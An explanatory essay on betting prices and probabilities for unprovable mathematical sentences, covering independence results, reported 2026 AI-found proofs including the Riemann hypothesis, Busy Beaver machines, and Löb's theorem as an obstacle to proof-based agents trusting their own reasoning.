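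However, a low sum doesn't show that a sentence is independent. The table gives fair prices, in cents, for a sentence and its negation under three payment rules, assuming the trader trusts PA. The last row covers one of Chaitin's random strings, after the tosses have produced an ordinary-looking result.

| Sentence | Ticket pays if true | Ticket pays if PA has a proof | Ticket pays if somebody produces a PA proof |
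|---|---|---|---|
| The googolth digit of pi is odd | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 | about 0 + about 0 |
| Rosser's sentence R | about 0 + about 100 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| This string of 11,021 coin tosses has complexity above 11,000 | almost 100 + almost 0 | 0 + almost 0 | 0 + almost 0 |

DaemonicSigil's market uses the rule in the last column, which treats the digit of pi much like R. The market therefore doesn't distinguish a proof that is too long to write from one that doesn't exist. The rule in the middle column does, but nobody could run a market on it, because no general method exists for determining that a sentence has no proof.

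### The rule that makes prices sum to $1

An earlier post in the series, *Logical Share Splitting*, introduced a rule that pushes the sum up to $1. A trader may swap a ticket on A and a ticket on B for a ticket on "A and B" and a ticket on "A or B", or do the reverse. If a ticket pays $1 when its statement is true, the swap never changes the total payout, because each pair pays $2 if A and B are both true, $1 if only one is, and nothing if neither is.

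Suppose a ticket on R costs 20 cents and a ticket on "not R" costs 30 cents. A trader buys both for 50 cents and swaps them for a ticket on "R and not R" and a ticket on "R or not R". The first is worthless, but "R or not R" is a theorem of classical logic, so the trader redeems the second for $1. Traders will keep doing this until the prices of R and "not R" sum to $1. If the sum goes above $1, they can do the swap in reverse and sell the resulting pair.

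The rule fixes the sum of the two prices but not how it is split between them. Prices of 80 cents for R and 20 cents for "not R" are just as safe from this trade as the reverse prices, even though R is false. Nobody can redeem a ticket on R by itself, so its owner has to pair it with a ticket on "not R" or find a buyer.

Logical induction has a similar feature. According to *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, its market pays for a sentence when PA proves it, but will always exchange a sentence and its negation together for $1, even if PA can neither prove nor disprove the sentence. *Market Logic I* recounts that an earlier draft of the theory used explicit exchange rules for this, while the published version lets traders bet on combinations of sentences. In both versions, the prices come to resemble classical probabilities only because classical logic is built into the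 market.

The trade doesn't work in intuitionistic logic, where the only way to prove "A or B" is to prove A or to prove B, so nobody can redeem a ticket on "R or not R" without first settling R. DaemonicSigil points out that automatic proof checkers fit this logic most naturally, although people can add "A or not A" as an extra axiom. Leaving that axiom out helps a sponsor who wants to reward either a proof or a refutation of a conjecture. The sponsor can issue both tickets because traders can't cash in the pairs without doing the mathematics.

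The change of logic matters less than one might expect. PA and its intuitionistic version prove and refute exactly the same Π₂ sentences. The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence, so a ticket on it could pay in one system exactly if it could pay in the other.

The usual argument that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences should add also assumes that every bet eventually settles. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* shows what remains of the argument without that assumption. Suppose an agent prices two mutually exclusive sentences at 60 cents each and "one or the other" at $1. A bookmaker can sell the agent both single tickets for $1.20 and buy the combined ticket for $1. If either sentence is proved, so is the combination, and the payout on the combined ticket covers the payout on the single one. The bookmaker keeps 20 cents.

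If the single tickets cost 20 and 30 cents, the bookmaker would have to do the opposite, selling the combined ticket for $1 and buying the other two for a total of 50 cents. But someone might prove the combination without proving either sentence. The bookmaker would owe $1 and hold two tickets that may never pay. So the argument shows only that the single prices can't sum to more than the price of the combination. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has proposed keeping the equality and replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which allows "R or not R" to have a probability below 1.

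### Whether truth needs a payout

The classical rules of probability suit beliefs about whether a sentence is true, and the weaker intuitionistic rules suit beliefs about whether it will eventually be proved. Both kinds of belief are legitimate. Someone who trusts PA can be nearly certain that R is false and also nearly certain that PA will never refute it, and no single probability for R could express both beliefs.

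A belief about whether something is true can make sense even if nobody could ever check it. For example, nobody will ever learn whether Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs on his head when he died, but there is a fact about it, and 50% seems a reasonable probability. We can imagine a bet on it, settled by a referee who knows the answer. If arithmetical statements have definite truth values, we can imagine the same kind of referee for R or for a bit of Chaitin's Ω.

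The comparison is weaker for Π₂ sentences such as the twin prime conjecture. Somebody could have counted Caesar's hairs, but no finite amount of checking would settle the conjecture. A person who thinks truth must be checkable in principle could therefore accept the bet on Caesar and reject the one on twin primes. And if pluralists are right about the continuum hypothesis, there is no answer for the referee to know. Being 70% confident in the hypothesis would then have to mean something else, such as being 70% confident that mathematicians will adopt an axiom that implies it.

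### Waiting for axioms and betting on consequences

Tickets that can't pay under PA might pay later if the market accepts new axioms. Adding "PA is consistent" would make the ticket on "not R" pay at once. PA already proves that if PA is consistent, "not R" is true, so the exchange rules let a trader swap a ticket on "not R" for one on "PA is consistent". The ticket on "not R" should therefore cost at least as much as the one on "PA is consistent".

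One reader of *Logical Share Splitting* asked whether it makes sense to put a price on the truth of ZFC's axioms. Someone suggested in reply that the market choose one basic system and translate claims about other systems into claims about Turing machines. A ticket on "ZFC proves S" could then pay when somebody produced the proof, and a contradiction in ZFC wouldn't ruin the rest of the market. But that ticket is a bet on what ZFC proves, so it could pay even if S were false.

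Another reader suggested issuing tickets on ZFC's axioms and on their negation. But if the basic system is too weak to prove the axioms, nobody could redeem a ticket on them, and the original problem remains.

New axioms can also lead to payouts for bets on false sentences. R is false, but PA doesn't refute it, so adding R as an axiom creates no contradiction, and everyone who bet on R would collect $1. A later payout is evidence of truth only if there was a good reason to accept the axiom.

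People can also bet on what an unprovable sentence implies. If "not R" is true, Rosser's program doesn't print "true" in its first million steps or its first billion, and running the program that long settles each bet. Anyone who gives "not R" a probability of 70% should give each of these consequences at least 70%.

*Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* describes a reasoner that relies on such evidence instead of proofs. It would gather "ever-stronger corroborations" of arithmetical sentences and, with enough computing power, come to believe that PA is consistent if it is. No computable function could estimate how long this would take. The idea can work for Π₁ sentences, because a reasoner can grow more confident in each one until a counterexample appears. But according to the post, the system should also get closer and closer to correct reasoning about the integers in general.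 Tarski's result about truth rules this out for any program whose estimates converge.

A long run of successful checks can also mislead. A standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, called li(x), is too high for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many larger values of x.

How much confidence such checks justify depends partly on what a person expected beforehand. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproven statements using probability and the theory of algorithms. He connects the model with the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a result with high probability instead of certainty, and argues that such proofs would unavoidably involve some subjectivity. Two careful people could therefore see the same checks and still disagree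 about the fair price of a bet.

Even these bets are unavailable for the continuum hypothesis (CH), because adding CH or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about the natural numbers. A bet on CH could pay out only if people found a reason to accept a new axiom about sets.

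## Whether famous unsolved problems are unprovable or only hard

Gödel's theorems guarantee that ZFC, if it is consistent, leaves some sentences undecided, but they don't establish how many of the problems mathematicians were already trying to solve are among them. If very few are, permanent uncertainty rarely affects anyone's work, but if many are, some of the most famous searches for proofs will fail unless people adopt new axioms. The history of famous problems gives some evidence about how many are undecidable.

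### Problems that turned out to be independent

Besides the continuum hypothesis (CH), another famous problem that ZFC cannot settle is a question by the Russian mathematician Mikhail Suslin, published in 1920, about the order of the points on the real line. The line has no ends and no gaps, and some countable set of points, such as the fractions, comes arbitrarily close to every point. (A set is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Suslin replaced this last condition with a weaker one, that every collection of non-overlapping intervals is countable, and asked whether the real line is still the only order that fits. About fifty years later, logicians showed that ZFC can neither prove nor refute that it is. Adding CH as an axiom would still leave the question open.

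An abelian group is a system with addition and subtraction where the order of adding doesn't matter. In a free abelian group, every element is a sum of basic elements in exactly one way. All free groups share a property concerning how they can arise from larger groups when a copy of the integers collapses to zero. Around 1950 the mathematician J. H. C. Whitehead asked whether only free groups have this property. Karl Stein proved in 1951 that the answer is yes for countable groups, but Saharon Shelah showed in 1973 that ZFC cannot settle the question for all groups.

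The table shows how the answers to four questions depend on the axioms we add to ZFC. One choice is to add the axiom that every set belongs to Gödel's restricted universe, which makes CH true. The other is to assume CH is false and add Martin's axiom, which roughly means that infinite sets smaller than the set of real numbers behave like countable ones.

| Question | Field | Every set is in Gödel's universe | CH is false and Martin's axiom holds |
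|---|---|---|---|
| Do Suslin's conditions fit only the real line? | Ordered sets | No | Yes |
| Are all groups with Whitehead's property free? | Algebra | Yes | No |
| If a family of analytic functions takes only countably many values at each point, is the family countable? | Complex analysis | No | Yes |
| What is the projective dimension of the fractions of real polynomials in three variables? | Algebra | 2 | 3 |

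The last answer is a small whole number, but the question is about polynomials whose coefficients can be any real numbers. Independent problems in topology and functional analysis also involve uncountable sets or infinite structures of arbitrary size.

This pattern arises because most of these proofs use forcing or Gödel's restricted universe, which change the sets but not the natural numbers, so they cannot show that a sentence of arithmetic is independent. For such sentences, logicians have mostly relied on Gödel's theorems, for example by showing that a sentence implies ZFC's consistency. They can write down a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a whole-number solution if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC can't prove this. However, mathematicians weren't already trying to solve this equation when logicians constructed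 it.

No famous open problem about whole numbers is known to be independent of ZFC. Goodstein's theorem doesn't count, because ZFC proves it, and Goodstein had a proof 38 years before anyone knew that PA can't prove it. The lack of known examples is some evidence that such problems are rare, but we would also expect it if logicians lacked the tools to find them.

The record of solved problems would also include some that ZFC cannot settle. For example, a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would show that the conjecture is true, so mathematicians would list it as solved, even though the solution needed assumptions beyond ZFC.

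### Friedman's conjecture

In 1999 Harvey Friedman conjectured that every theorem about finite objects published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, can be proved in elementary function arithmetic (EFA). EFA has the usual rules for addition, multiplication and powers, but it allows induction only for properties that can be checked by a search up to a stated limit. It is much weaker than PA and cannot prove, for example, that for every n there is a number equal to a tower of n twos.

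The conjecture implies that EFA proves Fermat's last theorem, although the published proof uses far more abstract mathematics. EFA can't prove some natural theorems, such as Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which states that any large network can be divided into a limited number of parts with a fairly uniform pattern of links between most pairs of parts. The limit grows like a tower of twos as the required uniformity increases, and EFA can't prove that such large numbers always exist. PA does prove the lemma, so EFA's failure is no reason to expect that number theorists will need new axioms.

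If Friedman is right, a typical theorem about numbers can be proved from axioms much weaker than those of PA, let alone ZFC. But his conjecture covers only statements that already have published proofs. A true sentence that ZFC can't prove would not normally become a theorem in the *Annals*, so the conjecture could hold even if a tenth of the open problems in number theory were independent of ZFC.

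Friedman himself has spent decades constructing fairly simple statements about finite objects that follow from large-cardinal axioms but not from ZFC. So a statement can be independent of ZFC even if it is only about finite objects. It is still significant that ordinary research had not produced any such statements and he had to look for them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People have sometimes suspected that the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is unprovable. It is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

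This does not look like something one could test by checking whole numbers, but Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(n) < e^γ × n × log log n

for every whole number n above 5,040. Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and the logarithms are natural ones. For n = 5,040, the left side is 19,344 and the right side about 19,237, so the inequality fails. For n = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side about 39,878, so it holds. If the hypothesis were false, some larger n would break the inequality by a margin that a computer could detect. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a Π₁ sentence.

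Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, dated 20 November 2026 and found with Anthropic's model Claude, has 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent programs checked it, and both the statement and the proof are correct. For two of the programs, there are also formal proofs, which take set theory for granted, that the program never accepts an incorrect proof.

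Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the size of the exported proof as about 61.6 gigabytes. One checker verified it all in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 parallel threads. People and machines took 167 years to find the proof, which makes it an extreme example of the gap between finding a proof and checking it. Its length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. lsernau, in *grh-lean*, has posted a short Lean proof of the generalized hypothesis.

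Sutherland also lists the axioms that the proof uses, which are the three standard ones in Lean:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` picks an example of any kind of object that exists, and "S or not S" follows from it.

None of these was chosen to make the Riemann hypothesis come out true. Lean's theory is stronger than ZFC, so the list doesn't strictly show that ZFC proves the hypothesis, though there is no reason to think the proof needs the extra strength. Either way, the hypothesis was proved from assumptions mathematicians already used for other purposes, so it was hard but not absolutely unprovable.

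The proof removed doubt about whether the hypothesis is true but gave people little understanding of why. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempts to get readable text from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, complained that the result does not answer the question "why?" at all. On the same day, the president of the American Mathematical Society released a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Many number theorists were waiting for further checks before judging it.

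### How many problems fell in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems resolved around the same time. djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade.

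OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the problems (about 234) and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Three proofs had been withdrawn by 10 October. A result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. Many mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, but for those now solved, proofs evidently existed and could be found.

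An independence proof would also count as a resolution, but most of these problems were clearly settled in other ways. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples and most of the others as general proofs or disproofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and their titles describe algorithms, lower bounds and solved conjectures, but no independence proofs. The release's results in logic could still include an independence proof.

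The release includes a result about undecidability that is easy to confuse with an independence result. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's model extended this result to solutions in fractions. The extension is an ordinary theorem that settles an open problem, but it implies that independent sentences exist in this area. As with statements that a program never halts, every sound formal system fails to prove some true statements of the form "this equation has no solution in fractions".

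### What failure tells us about a problem

How much should a long failure to solve a problem make us suspect that it is unprovable? For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The fraction still open after t years was close to 2^(−t/117), so about half were settled within 117 years.

At that rate, 37% of conjectures would still be open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge proved it, so its long survival was unremarkable. About 19% would stay open for as long as Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

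Suppose these figures describe provable and refutable problems, while unprovable ones stay open forever. An unprovable problem is then about 5.4 times as likely as a provable or refutable one to stay open for 284 years. Someone who initially gave Goldbach's conjecture a 1% chance of being unprovable should now give it about 5%, and someone who started at 20% should now be at about 57%. The centuries of failure are some evidence that the conjecture is unprovable, but the result depends more on the starting estimate, which can't be derived from that failure.

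The half-life could also be misleading. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make problems look easier than they are. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would have the opposite effect. In principle, the curve could show whether some conjectures are unprovable. If a fifth could never be settled, the fraction still open would level off at 20% instead of falling towards zero. But there are too few very old conjectures to tell whether it levels off.

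### What the successes can and cannot rule out

None of the 32 famous problems that were solved was unprovable, but this doesn't show that the others are probably provable too, because the 32 are on the list only because somebody solved them. A problem with no proof, no refutation and no independence proof could not have been included, so we would expect the 32 to be provable on any view. The inference would be reasonable if somebody had picked 32 problems at random and then found out whether each was provable.

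By itself, solving 32 of the 100 problems shows only that at most 68 are beyond reach. Any further conclusion depends on how quickly the others are solved. In the table, every problem within reach is assumed to have the same chance of being solved in each six-month period, and that chance is set so that the expected number solved after six months is always 32.

| Problems out of reach | Chance for each of the others, per six months | Solved after 6 months | Solved after 12 months | Solved eventually |
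|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32 | 54 | 100 |
| 20 | 40% | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 50 | 64% | 32 | 44 | 50 |
| 68 | 100% | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The first six months fit every row equally well. A second count could separate the extremes, but it would barely distinguish 0 from 20, and chance could easily move the total by a few problems. A slowdown in progress wouldn't be enough to show that many problems are out of reach, because the easiest ones are probably solved first. Even if many were out of reach, better AI models could keep the pace up for a while.

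The successes do refute stronger pessimism, such as the belief that nine in ten of these problems are unprovable. If that were true, we would expect at most about ten solutions, however good the methods became. The successes also make it hard to argue that a problem must be unprovable because generations of experts have failed to solve it.

However, the successes slightly raise the probability that a problem still open is unprovable. If a typical provable problem had a 32% chance of being solved in those six months, remaining unsolved multiplies a problem's odds of being unprovable by about 1.5. The person who had reached a 5% probability that Goldbach's conjecture is unprovable should move to about 7%. The increase is small because most provable problems also remained unsolved.

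OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it gave the model about 4,000 problems, so more than 3,600 produced no published result. If 400 of those were independent of ZFC, the model's failure on them would look much like its other failures. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September that no clear boundary separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because companies would not disclose their negative results. He added that hard problems certainly still exist, since difficulty has no upper limit and some problems are undecidable.

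The choice of problems also affects how common independence appears. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking based on comparisons by language models, puts 117 of its 500 problems under number theory and arithmetic geometry but only 18 under logic, foundations and set theory, so most of the list comes from fields where independence has been rare. Problems like Suslin's and Whitehead's also tend to drop off lists of open problems once they are proved independent, which makes the lists look more solvable than mathematics as a whole.

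### Problems that nobody chose

Busy Beaver research avoids some of these selection effects because it covers every small Turing machine, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. Researchers have settled which of the five-state machines halt. Removing redundant machines leaves about 33 billion with six states, and Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 1,214 of these, or roughly one in 27 million, were still undecided.

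This suggests that very short questions about programs are almost always answerable, but some of the few exceptions look extremely hard. The best known is whether a machine called Antihydra halts. Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x by 3x/2 and an odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

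We can track the machine's progress with a score that starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if the score ever drops below 0. After the eight numbers above, the score is 10. If odd and even numbers come up as randomly as fair coin flips, the score will tend to keep rising.

Let p be the chance that the score ever falls one point below its current level. Half the time, the next number is odd and this happens at once. Otherwise the score rises by 2 and has to fall three points, which has probability p³. So

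p = 1/2 + p³/2.

Let p be the chance that the score ever falls one point. The solutions for p between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The smaller one applies because the score tends to rise. The chance of ever falling N points is then pᴺ. Blanchard and colleagues' estimate uses N = 1,073,720,885, which makes the chance of halting less than one in 10^224,000,000.

This is very high confidence, but it isn't a proof. The numbers in the sequence are not random, but the calculation assumes that they behave as if they were. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this kind have predicted with probability 1 that a machine would halt when it provably never does. They expect a proof for Antihydra to be very hard because its rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody has shown that the Antihydra question is independent of PA or ZFC.

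It is less certain whether other six-state machines run forever. One has an estimated chance of only 3/5, so a bet on it, unlike a bet on Antihydra, would be worth making at close to even odds.

### Small machines for famous conjectures

A famous conjecture can also be restated as a question about whether a fairly small machine halts. A 25-state machine, whose construction has been checked in Lean, halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 15-state machine does the same for Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 has at least one digit 2 when written in base 3. In base 3, 256 is 100111, which has no 2, and 512 is 200222.

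The number of states is a poor measure of how hard a question is. The machine for the Riemann hypothesis has 744 states and Antihydra has only six, yet we don't know whether either one halts. A small machine means that the question can be stated briefly, but a brief question can still need a long proof or have none.

These machines connect the conjectures to the Busy Beaver numbers. If ZF proves the value of S(25), it also settles Goldbach's conjecture, so ZF can't prove that value if the conjecture is independent of ZF. A proof of the conjecture would not be enough to find S(25), because the other 25-state machines include copies of Antihydra with 19 unused states.

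## What an agent needs to know in order to act

Nobody will ever have to make a practical decision that depends on the continuum hypothesis, and the same may be true of S(748). Mennen thinks this is typical, and that only uncertainty about resolvable sentences matters in practice, because physics appears to be computable. If it is, then whenever people know the relevant facts about the world and lack only the mathematical knowledge to predict something, some finite calculation would give them the answer.

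### Questions with a finite calculation behind them

Mennen's example is an eavesdropper who has intercepted an encrypted message. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, and the eavesdropper could try them one by one until the message made sense. Trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The eavesdropper has a method that works and lacks only the computing power to use it.

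The designer of the encryption system has a question that looks harder. Cryptographers often call a system secure if any efficient attack's chance of success shrinks towards zero as keys get longer without limit. This is a claim about infinitely many key lengths, and perhaps the usual axioms don't settle it. But the designer only needs to know whether any program up to some size can break keys of the lengths people will use, in a reasonable time and with a worthwhile chance of success. There are finitely many such programs and keys, so a big enough computer could test every program on every key.

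The two questions can have very different answers. For example, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis eventually grows more slowly than exponentially, but the algorithm saves no time on any input that a computer could store.

Mennen's premise about physics is plausible but unproven. Duda surveys proposals for unusual computers in *Computational complexity versus physics* and concludes that computing anything a Turing machine can't would require some unbounded resource. Duda put forward two of these proposals, but still thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build a machine more powerful than a quantum computer, because that would require new physics.

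If Mennen is right, theorems about what probabilities converge to are not much use to an agent. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that coherent probabilities assign probability 1 to the output of every computation that halts. An agent that can't finish a computation still needs a good estimate of its output.

### General truths that shorten particular calculations

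A reader of Mennen's argument objected that agents also need general truths. For example, n objects can be arranged in n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n. For 100 objects, that is about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders. Finding the first digit of that number by counting the orders one by one would take more operations than the universe can have performed so far, by Lloyd's estimate. With the rule, it takes fewer than 100 multiplications. But the rule covers every n, so checking cases could never confirm it.

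Mennen replied that each case of the rule is resolvable. We can know in advance that counting would settle whether 100 objects have 100! orders, even if we haven't noticed why the rule always works. So an agent can give that case a probability without giving one to the general rule. He also suggested that a reasoner could try many rules of thumb and rely on those with a good record. Some of these rules of thumb might estimate whether a general claim is true, to help predict something a calculation can check. These estimates wouldn't have to be probabilities, because nobody could settle a bet on the general claim.

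The reader agreed that probabilities might be the wrong tool for general claims, but thought an agent that couldn't reason about such claims would lose to agents that could.

PA proves the n! rule easily, so the objection is more serious for general claims that a system can't prove, such as PA's own consistency. An agent that trusts PA can rely today on Con(googol), the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction within a googol symbols. An agent that waits for PA to prove Con(googol) will in practice never see a proof. So a sentence that PA can't resolve can still be useful for what it implies about sentences that PA can resolve.

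Logical induction gives Mennen a partial answer, because a logical inductor based on PA learns to rely on statements like Con(googol) without ever being certain that PA is consistent. But it isn't guaranteed to learn this before it has to act.

### A device that pays until a program halts

Even if physics is computable, a choice can depend on what happens over an unlimited future. Suppose a device runs a program at a million steps a day and pays its owner $1 each day until the program halts. The owner values money 1% less for each day of waiting, so a dollar in k days is worth 0.99ᵏ dollars now. If the program never halts, the payments are worth

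1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

dollars. If it halts after N payments, they are worth 100 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ) dollars.

An ordinary computer can simulate the first 1,000 days, or a billion steps, in advance. If the program is still running at the end, the later payments together are worth at most 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about $0.004. The owner then knows the device's value to within half a cent, even if nobody can prove whether the program ever halts.

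| Days simulated without the program halting | Least the device can be worth | Most it can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | $50.02 | $100 |
| 100 | $63.40 | $100 |
| 300 | $95.10 | $100 |
| 500 | $99.34 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $99.996 | $100 |

If the device costs $95, simulating 299 days of the program's run is enough to decide whether to buy it. The device is worth more than $95 if the program is still running at that point, and less if it has halted. The same method works for any price below $100, although prices very close to $100 need a longer simulation. At $100 or more, nobody would gain by buying. So one procedure makes the right decision for every program and every price, although no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

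Without discounting, the right choice can depend entirely on the unprovable sentence. Suppose the owner has to choose between this device and a steady one that pays 50 cents a day forever. With discounting, the steady device is worth $50, so the owner should prefer the halting device if its program runs for at least 69 days. An owner who doesn't discount should prefer it only if the program never halts, because then its lead over the steady device grows without limit. If the program halts, even after a trillion years, the steady device eventually catches up, and its lead then grows without limit. A simulation can settle the choice only if the program halts, which would show that the steady device is better.

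If the program is the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, ZF can't prove that the halting device is the better choice, assuming ZF is consistent. Someone who trusts ZF would choose the device anyway, and would be acting on a sentence that ZF can't prove. How confident they should be before choosing it is also hard to say, because a mistake in either direction would bring an unlimited loss.

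Discounting doesn't help if the payments grow faster than the discount shrinks them. If both devices doubled their payments every day, the choice would again depend on whether the program ever halts. A patient owner also has to look further ahead. If money lost only 0.01% of its value per day, an endless stream would be worth $10,000, and about $9,050 of that would come after day 1,000. The owner would need to simulate about a hundred times as many days to estimate the value with the same relative precision.

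Most real choices are like the discounted case, even for people who care about the future as much as the present. If a device has a 1% chance each day of breaking down permanently, its expected payments follow the same formula.

### When to stop searching and act

An agent should continue a calculation only if the result might change what it does. Suppose the halting device costs $60. If the buyer simulates 92 days without a halt, the device is worth at least $60.33, so the buyer can stop simulating. A longer simulation might reveal that the program halts on day 500, but the device would still be worth buying.

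A search for a proof is more difficult because the searcher may not know whether a proof exists. Suppose a proof is worth $30 and each hour of searching costs $1. The searcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a proof exists, and that if it does, each hour has a 10% chance of finding it. The first hour therefore has a 5% chance of success, which is worth $1.50 on average, more than the $1 it costs.

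Each failed hour makes it less likely that a proof exists. After seven failures, the probability has fallen to about 32%. An eighth hour would have a 3.2% chance of success, worth about 97 cents. That is less than the hour costs, so the searcher should stop even though a proof may still exist.

If computing became ten times cheaper, the same searcher would continue for 32 hours and give up with a 3% chance that a proof exists. Cheaper computing leaves less doubt when it is time to act, but the searcher still doesn't know that there is no proof.

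The weak point is the source of the starting estimates. One source is past success rates. OpenAI's release in October 2026 covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, or about 9%. If each attempt cost $500 and had the same chance of success, an attempt would be worthwhile for anyone who would gain more than about $5,400 from a result. The agent must also make these estimates much faster than it searches, or it would spend all its time deciding how long to think.

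### Löb's theorem and trusting one's own proofs

Unprovability is a more direct problem for an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to know whether its own proofs are reliable. Ideally, the agent would prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" for every sentence S. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA proves "if PA proves S, then S" only if PA already proves S, which makes the guarantee useless.

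The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". Adding "not S" to PA as an axiom gives a system that proves that PA doesn't prove S, since otherwise S would be true. But if PA doesn't prove S, adding "not S" creates no contradiction. This reasoning can be formalized in the enlarged system, so the system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, so PA proves S.

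*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may take some action only after proving a condition A. Suppose the machine proves "A is true, or A is provable". A person would say that the action is justified, because anything provable is true. But the machine can't infer A from "A is provable".

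For example, let A be "PA is consistent". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including A. So PA proves that A is true or provable, but if PA is sound, it proves neither that A is true nor that A is provable. Letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable wouldn't help, because it wouldn't have that proof either. Adding new axioms doesn't help, because Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger system.

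The same difficulty arises when an agent wants to build a successor. Suppose both use PA, and the successor may do only what it can prove safe. Before switching it on, the agent wants to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can do this only for actions it can already prove safe. It could trust a successor that uses a weaker system, just as ZFC can prove PA consistent, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the last.

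This restriction is strange because people delegate without checking every detail in advance. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to their future self. They use the term "Löbian obstacle" for the problem as it affects agents that rely on proofs.

Simply telling the agent to trust its future self can lead to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants to press a button, and any day will do. On Monday it trusts itself to get the button pressed later, so it waits. It reasons the same way on Tuesday and every day after that, so it never presses the button, even though it is never inconsistent.

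According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), ordinary theories of knowledge and belief have the same problem. Many models in economics, philosophy and computer science assume that an agent knows every theorem, draws the logical consequences of what it knows, and knows what it knows. If the agent can also consider sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions meet the conditions of Löb's theorem. The models usually add that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable, so the theory is inconsistent. The result is the same if the models make only the weaker assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

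A faster search doesn't remove the obstacle, because Löb's theorem applies to proofs of any length. An agent with unlimited time still couldn't prove in general that its proofs are reliable.

### Trust that stops short of certainty

Probabilities let an agent trust itself without being completely certain. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. In their approach, an agent can have beliefs about its own probabilities. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, it is certain that the probability lies strictly between a and b.

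The difficult case is the sentence G, "the agent's probability for G is below 1". If that probability were 0.8, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.9, and therefore certain that G was true. Its probability for G would then be 1, not 0.8. The same contradiction follows for any other value below 1, so the probability must be 1.

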